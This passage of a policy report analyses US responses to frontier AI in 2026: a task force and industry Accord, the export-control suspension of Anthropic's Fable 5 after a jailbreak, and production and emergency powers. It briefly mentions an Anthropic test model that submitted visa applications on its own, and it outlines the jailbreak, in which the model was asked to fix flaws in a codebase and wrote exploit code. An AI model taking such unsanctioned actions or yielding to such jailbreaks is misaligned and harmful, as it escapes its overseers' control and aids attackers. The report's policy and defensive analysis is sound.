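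*Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The outside advisers are former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, on national security, and David Sacks, an investor who coordinated the administration's AI policy until March, on technology.

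Most of what the public knows about the charter comes from a copy that POLITICO obtained. Three people familiar with the discussions confirmed that it was authentic, according to the Croatian outlet N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. The charter gives the group a broad remit to work out how government and industry should respond to AI threats to national security and civil liberties. Its main tasks are these:

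- Report to Trump within 120 days on the risks of AI, including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation.
- Recommend ways to protect financial services, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, with particular attention to biological threats and the water supply.
- Examine whether the law should require developers to notify the government of breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

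The group adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). If the 120 days run from that meeting, they end on 12 February 2027. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles can extend the group's work or transfer its functions to another agency.

At the same meeting, the group commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and what the task force calls "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

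Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross will run a working group on the Accord. Cairncross's office was one of the two that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards). Such a system would fill a large gap, because the Accord does not require developers to tell the government about security incidents.

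In the week of the meeting, the group's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. Stan reports that the group's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The task force cannot fine a company that reports late, but its leaders' agencies can pressure developers in other ways. The Pentagon, where Michael works, had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so a developer that wants government contracts has reason to report promptly even though no general federal rule requires it. But nobody has told companies which incidents count or how soon to report them, so officials could treat similar delays differently.

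It is unclear whether the reporting system will become compulsory. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group will consider how the government could use existing authorities to improve its response to incidents. Clayton has said that the group will also consider what Congress could do. Biden's 2023 order set a precedent for a compulsory system by requiring reports on training.

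Some Democrats doubt that the group will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity, according to Hindustan Times.

### The December milestones

On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and set dates for the main steps in the Accord. The companies accepted some steps in firmer terms than others, as CNA's report of the White House statement shows.

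| Date | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing internal controls | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | The companies "will aim to" |

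None of these words creates a legal duty, but "will aim to" is the weakest, and it applies to the committee that is supposed to supervise everything else. Some reports blurred the difference. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) said the companies "must" have their committees meet, while *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) applied "will aim" to all the measures.

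Both reports say the companies will draw up cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by the end of December. Faisal adds that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The meeting also had a more immediate purpose, which was to respond to reports that an AI breakthrough might weaken older encryption. Officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

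Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to the Accord. It does, because until December a company could postpone every step without breaking a commitment. Now a company without an auditor on 1 January will have missed a deadline it accepted. Outsiders may not find out, though, because the companies agreed to announce their process for internal controls but not to name their auditors.

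Companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor may begin work before its client has decided what the controls should achieve. Faisal notes that audits have no completion deadline, so the board committees could meet in January to review compliance without an auditor's report. The task force's 120 days run out twelve days after the January deadline, and it may disband before any auditor has reported unless Wiles extends its term.

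### How the Accord compares with a financial audit

The four layers resemble the arrangements large companies use to keep their accounts accurate. Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term, has also pointed to finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry. It is therefore fair to judge the Accord by comparing it with financial audit.

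American companies with publicly traded shares must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts every year. Congress tightened the rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Auditors of larger listed companies now also judge the internal controls meant to keep the accounts accurate, checking whether each control is well designed and whether staff carry it out. An auditor under the Accord does not have to check whether the one-week rule is well designed.

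Companies prepare their financial accounts under published accounting principles, and their auditors follow rules from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Because these standards are shared, two competent auditors should reach similar conclusions about the same company, and investors can compare companies. The AI companies have so far promised only minimum "internal standards". If auditors for Anthropic and Meta both reported that all controls were working, nobody could tell from those reports which company was safer.

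The signatories may agree on a shared standard at their meetings, but they would then be writing the rules for their own audits. A standard is also hard to write, partly because the field is new. Accountants have had generations to settle how to value a factory or a debt, but AI researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model will behave the same way outside a test as inside one. A government standard written this year would face the same problem.

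The companies' power to choose and pay their own auditors is less of a defect than it seems, because listed companies do so too, though under stricter rules. A committee of a listed company's independent directors must appoint the auditor. The auditor may not own shares in the company or sell it certain kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. The oversight board also inspects the audit firms. The Accord uses the word "independent" but includes none of these rules, so an executive could choose a firm that the developer already pays for other safety work. An AI evaluator also needs the developer's permission to test unreleased models, and could lose that access after a harsh report.

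Enron's collapse shows why such rules matter. The company had an external auditor, Arthur Andersen, and a board audit committee, but in 2000 it paid Andersen more for consulting and other services than for the audit.

A listed company must also publish its auditor's opinion in its annual report, whereas the AI companies can keep theirs private. They have a good reason not to publish everything, since a report that described an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But investors in a listed company see only a short opinion, while the auditor's working papers stay confidential. AI developers could likewise publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work and its overall conclusion without giving attackers anything useful.

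The largest difference is the penalty. The SEC can take a company to court over false accounts, the oversight board can fine an auditor or bar it from the profession, and a chief executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. A developer that misses a date in the Accord, hires a weak auditor or ignores its findings faces no penalty under the agreement. It might face an action for deception if it falsely told customers that it had complied. Saying very little about compliance would reduce that risk, which gives developers a reason to keep quiet about their audits.

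### The case for acting quickly

Defenders of the Accord can answer that it should be compared with having no agreement, which was the alternative in September, rather than with a financial audit. Congress was deadlocked, and a treaty would take even longer because it would need the agreement of other governments and the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Under the Accord, the companies accepted named duties less than three months after the Hugging Face attack and should have auditors in place by the end of the year. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start," and later wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended.

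Johnson's complaint about obsolete proposals supports this argument, because companies can revise a one-page agreement at their next meeting, while a detailed statute may be out of date before it takes effect. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejects the whole approach. In a statement to NPR that Duball quotes, he argued that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers could reduce the risks. Under the Accord, a company that spends more time on safety can still lose customers to one that does the minimum.

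The Accord is better than nothing, as its defenders say, and the December dates have made it easier to check. But that is a weaker argument for stopping there. The Accord lacks a common standard, rules on independence, a publication requirement and a penalty, and companies have little reason to impose any of these on themselves. A short statute could add them to the duties that the six companies have already accepted.

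Legislation can sometimes pass within months. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act less than eight months after Enron filed for bankruptcy. But Bush was willing to sign such a law, while Trump has said that he does not want federal regulation of AI.

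## Export controls used to stop access to a model

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw two models within hours. Officials could not have compelled the withdrawal under the voluntary review or the Accord. Lutnick relied on export law. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export law to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market. The letter restricted only foreign access, and lawyers dispute whether export law allowed even that.

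### Licences, deemed exports and letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technical information that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does so through the Export Administration Regulations. A company that exports without a required BIS licence risks civil and criminal penalties.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. If a chip company in California shows controlled designs to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats the designs as exported to China. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or to people with certain protected status, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*.

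BIS usually publishes its licence requirements, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter that immediately requires a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and does not make them public.

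Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter to Anthropic on 16 June. He cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*:

- **Section 744.22 of the regulations.** BIS can require a licence where it finds an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use an item. The text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds two groups of other countries. Officials review applications under this section with a presumption that they will refuse.
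- **Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code.** This part of the 2018 Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Bloomberg's description of the letter, carried by Business Standard, matches the first of these. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

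Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but Lutnick demanded a licence for "any destination worldwide" and for any foreign person, which covered Canadian programmers as well as Russian intelligence agencies. The section also defines military-intelligence use narrowly, as developing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of a foreign military's intelligence units. Lutnick did not say how Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would contribute to such use.

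The second provision applies only to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* sets out this process and requires it to include a period for public comment (copy on LegalFix). S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. His answer is easier to defend if the letter was issued under section 744.22 than if it was a control on emerging technology.

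### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

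The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Lutnick gave no reasons. He told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign person access, and threatened penalties if it didn't. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the ban covered the company's own foreign employees.

The order allowed Americans in the United States to keep using Fable but barred foreign nationals there from doing so. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing them, also lost access.

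Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

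On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed licences, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became available again the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports. The company's own list is more specific:

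- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards.
- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the fixes for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

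Anthropic announced these as commitments, some of which continued work already under way. They could not be licence conditions once Lutnick had withdrawn the licence requirement. He had therefore used a binding control to obtain largely voluntary promises. The government also kept some influence over Mythos. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on which other American and foreign partners could have access to the model.

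### Competing accounts of the reason

David Sacks, the former White House AI coordinator, gave the administration's fullest early explanation. According to Rozenshtein (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both the administration and Anthropic had shown officials a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026). Sacks also said that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the flaw and that Fable would return as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026).

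Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. By its account, the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, which were minor and already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

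If those tests are right, the shutdown denied attackers very little, because they could have used Kimi instead. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. Officials reportedly saw a greater danger. According to Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government claimed that the jailbreak gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Officials published no tests to support this claim.

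In July, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that CAISI, not BIS, was responsible for such assessments. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Only Anthropic has reported the researchers' opinion. If its report is accurate, the government's own testers rated Fable's safeguards more highly than Sacks's account suggests.

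Another explanation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities.

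The evidence that the jailbreak triggered the controls is stronger than the evidence for the earlier dispute. Amazon would gain little from inventing a fault in a company it had invested in, and the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had addressed the fault. Two weeks after the letter, officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so their concern about cyber capabilities extended beyond Anthropic. The earlier dispute may still explain why they used a coercive tool against Anthropic but made only an informal request to OpenAI. It is unclear whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act before the order. Sacks said the company refused a request, while Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding".

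### What the order could reach

The letter worked as an emergency measure. Commerce acted three days after the models' release, using an existing statute and the threat of penalties, and did not have to wait for other departments.

The shutdown for Americans was a side effect, however. A developer able to verify nationality could obey a similar letter by cutting off only foreign users, and an American criminal could keep using the model. The government could therefore stop domestic use only because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, and other developers now have a reason to add such checks.

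Export law gives Commerce even less control over what happens inside a developer. American citizens and permanent residents could go on training a dangerous model, or running it for the company's own purposes, without exporting anything. The law can apply to foreign employees because they may handle the model itself. But Rozenshtein points out that excluding them can be counterproductive, because some may be the researchers needed to repair the fault, and a lasting ban would make it harder for American companies to hire foreign experts.

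Without a public standard, the order was difficult to contest or learn from. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to restore access. Developers need those answers to know whether their next models could be treated the same way.

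Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each technique on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that reveals only flaws Kimi can also find would score low on added capability. The standard would give officials a clearer threshold for action, but the companies that wrote it would have an interest in setting that threshold high.

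The order also hurt people who use these models for defence. InfoQ reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the shutdown harmed cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives, even inferior ones. Foreign banks and ministries now know that Washington can cut off an American model without notice, though an 18-day interruption may not drive many customers away permanently.

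Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that officials bypassed the new voluntary review and used the "fastest and least answerable instrument" they had. According to CNA, Lutnick said on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", language one would expect from a licensing authority.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

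A model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Anthropic's customers send questions to a server and get answers back, but never receive the weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) therefore describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, not possession of the technology.

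Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the attempt to control foreigners' use of Anthropic's models unprecedented. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic had sent or released something controlled to a user abroad, or had made a release to a foreign user in the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an oral or written exchange.

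A Fable user sees none of the model's weights, design or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Tech Policy Press similarly writes that Congress and BIS designed export control law for separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a hosted model is continuously available.

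One of the government's two main replies concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a vast number of questions and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way, so remote access can eventually transfer something close to the technology. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

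Rozenshtein raises the other reply, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including certain tools for cyberattacks. If Fable explained to a foreign user how to build such a tool, Anthropic would have released that information in the ordinary sense. This is the stronger argument, but it supports a ban on particular answers better than a ban on the whole model. Lutnick named the models in his letter and did not mention their outputs.

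In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. A court could read the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover such access, although a bill that has passed only one chamber is weak evidence of what an older statute means.

| Activity | Can export controls reach it? |
|---|---|
| Sending unpublished weights abroad | Yes, if BIS requires a licence |
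| Giving a foreign employee in the United States direct access to the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Answering questions from a user abroad | Disputed |
| Answering questions from a foreign user in the United States | Doubtful, because the user sees no underlying technology |
| Serving American citizens and permanent residents inside the country | No |
| Training or internal use by those same groups | No |
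| Letting anyone download published weights | Generally no |

### Published weights and software as speech

The export regulations exempt published software, and developers of open models publish their weights. Harvard Law Review argues that Anthropic could plausibly have claimed the exemption for Fable because so many people used it. That argument seems weak, because none of those users could obtain a copy of the model.

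The exemption fits open models much better, and controlling them is also harder in practice because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but Reddie notes that it left out open-weight models because officials could not contain them after publication. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Commerce can therefore act more easily against a company that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can monitor misuse, than against one that has published its model's weights.

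The exemption for published material partly reflects the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software online. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999 but withdrew the decision so that more of its judges could rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Neither case ended the government's power to restrict software, because a court can recognise code as speech and still allow a restriction if the government has a strong enough reason.

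Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because no programmer can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. A model's answers are ordinary text, and users could argue that the government is stopping them from receiving information. Officials would reply that they are restricting a tool that can break into computers, even if it also conveys ideas. If a court did treat access as speech, the form of the June order would weaken the government's case, because judges are especially suspicious of licensing systems with no clear standard for officials, no deadline for a decision and no prompt review in court.

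### Limited review in court

A company that objects to an agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress largely barred such suits over export controls. The U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure* exempts the Commerce Department's work under the 2018 Act from the usual rulemaking requirements and judicial review provisions, with narrow exceptions.

The exemption continues an older policy. ACUS, a federal body that studies agency procedure, described licensing decisions under the previous export statute as "final and unreviewable". The National Academies found a few ways to seek review under that statute and noted that companies could challenge penalties far more easily than administrative decisions.

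A developer could still argue that Commerce had acted outside its statute altogether or had violated the Constitution. It could also ignore the letter and contest the penalty, but it would risk criminal charges to get a hearing. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and resumed service sooner than most lawsuits would have allowed.

One Anthropic customer did sue. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers in Canada who lost access to the models. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". Congress exempted such materials from control under a separate emergency-powers statute, but the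 export regulations contain no identical limit, so the argument would help most if the government relied on emergency powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave Legion the main thing it wanted and made a ruling on remote access less likely.

### Export controls after June

Officials have kept the option of sending another letter. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. Developers deciding whether to submit a model for voluntary review have to take that warning seriously, even if Commerce's legal position is uncertain.

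Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a formal rule on remote access, but it covers chips rather than models. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from evading export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

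Under the main test, according to Katten, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips or servers if it knows that the receiving data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of what the chips can do. Businesses have 90 days to adjust.

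BIS avoided the legal problem in the Anthropic case by requiring a licence for hardware shipments. These are plainly exports, so the rule does not depend on treating remote use as an export. BIS also published a threshold and gave companies time to comply. The rule sets no comparable threshold for access to models, and a developer that received a letter like Lutnick's would still have to ask Commerce what it had done wrong.

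## Production, emergency and purchasing powers

The export letter of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's users but left the company free to train its next model. Three other powers might affect training more directly: the Defense Production Act, the emergency statute behind most American sanctions, and the government's choice of what to buy. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, and days later it used purchasing law to shut the company out of defence work. Also in February, the Supreme Court narrowed the emergency statute.

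### What remains of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. In 1953 it let several of the original powers expire, including those to requisition property and to control wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president therefore cannot use the Act to take over a data centre, but can still prioritise defence orders, allocate scarce supplies, subsidise production and demand information.

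Recent presidents have used the Act widely. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists uses for the COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine, clean energy and mineral production. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a general-purpose tool of economic intervention that rests on an ever-expanding definition of national defence. The statutory definition already includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a president could easily argue that it covers a model that can break into power companies. Using the Act to stop a worrying training run would be harder, because Congress designed it to get things made.

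### Reports on training runs

Section 705 lets the president demand information needed to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. He can require reports, issue subpoenas and inspect a company's records and premises. Officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no other agency has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

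The Commerce Department normally uses such surveys to find weak points in manufacturing. In November 2026 it announced a survey with the Pentagon, covering about 500 manufacturers, on what holds back industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. President Biden applied the power to AI in Executive Order 14110, directing the department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. He set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

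Developers had to report:

- their training plans, and the physical and cyber protections around the work;
- who held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them against theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and what the company had done in response.

The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to compel such reports. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly notices, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

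Officials can use this power to ask how a developer protects its model weights, but not to require better protection or halt training. They can demand the results of tests the developer has already run, though it could fairly object to an order to run new ones, because that goes beyond supplying information. The reports would still be useful, because officials need to know about a training run before they can act against it.

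A developer that sued over the reporting rule would argue that Congress intended surveys of factories and suppliers, not permanent monitoring of software companies. That challenge would probably fail if the questions stayed close to defence and infrastructure, because the military already relies on these models and answering questions is a small burden for a frontier developer. Trump could revive the rule without Congress as long as the Act is in force.

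### Priority orders and allocation

To place a priority order, an agency first decides that a contract promotes national defence and then gives the contract a rating. The supplier must normally accept the order and fill it before unrated work. A supplier that wilfully refuses risks the same penalties as under section 705.

At a meeting with Anthropic on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its models without its restrictions on military use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He did not carry out the threat. If he had, Anthropic could have cited Commerce regulations that let a supplier reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not accept its regular terms of sale.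 Anthropic would have said that it had never sold a version without those restrictions. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model and that only the contract would change. No court has decided whether a developer's rules of use count as regular terms of sale.

An agency could use a rated order to buy access to a finished model for testing ahead of other customers, because the developer already sells such access. It would have much more trouble ordering access to a half-trained model that is not for sale. The agency could also write security requirements into a rated contract, but these would cover the work for the government and would not necessarily protect the developer's other models.

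The allocation power comes closest to letting the government halt a training run. Under Commerce's regulations, officials can issue a directive ordering a company to stop making something or to use its facilities for another purpose. They may use allocation only if supplies are too short to meet defence needs through priority orders, or if those orders would badly disrupt the rest of the economy. To stop a training run, they would have to find that the country lacked computing power for defence and needed the developer's chips. A finding that the model was dangerous would not be enough, and even a real shortage of chips would not give them a reason to stop a dangerous run before a safe one.

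### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has sometimes let it lapse, most recently in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the next expiry date as 30 September 2026. A pending bill would extend the Act by five years, and Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed the same extension, to 30 September 2031.

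Trump invoked the Act for oil production on 22 October, three weeks after the September deadline, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. That suggests Congress had extended the Act, but the article does not mention this, and the current expiry date is uncertain. Congress may have renewed it briefly alongside the stopgap funding law. That law runs until 11 December, when several other authorities also expire, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

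If the Act has lapsed, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, although they can arguably still place rated orders under existing rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The information power in section 705 remains available for two years after the Act ends.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which does not expire, could help developers that wanted to slow down together. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The president must first find a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it. The section would remove one common objection to a joint pause, that rivals who agree to limit production may be breaking competition law.

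### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Violations can bring heavy fines and up to 20 years in prison.

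These terms fit a foreign developer well. If officials thought that Moonshot's Kimi K3 endangered American networks, the president could forbid American companies to pay for its service and freeze Moonshot's assets in the United States. He would have a weak case against an American developer that trained a model in Texas with its own staff, because neither the threat nor the property would be foreign. Government lawyers might point to foreign investment, such as the Japanese company SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, and the Treasury reads "interest" broadly. But a share in a company is not obviously an interest in each of its training runs, and the threat would still be domestic.

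The Commerce Department's rules on foreign technology in American networks, which Trump ordered in 2019, rest mainly on the same statute. They apply to technology from suppliers under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Commerce must find that a transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. It then normally issues an initial decision, gives the parties 30 days to respond, and bans the transaction or sets conditions. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Commerce could review a Chinese model in the same way, but the rules don't cover an American developer with no ties to a foreign adversary.

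In January 2024, Commerce also proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign clients who train large models on their computers. The proposal fit the statute because it covered only transactions involving a foreign party.

Even if the government restricted only foreign models, it would face the exemption for "informational materials", such as books, films and news, that Legion LegalTech cited in its suit over Fable. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress later passed a separate statute on TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. Users of Kimi could claim that its answers are also informational materials.

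### The tariff ruling and the major-questions doctrine

Under the major-questions doctrine, when the executive claims a power of great economic and political importance, judges may expect Congress to have granted it clearly. The doctrine is meant to keep officials from finding a sweeping new power in a vague phrase of an old statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), for example, the Supreme Court rejected an environmental rule that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal nationwide.

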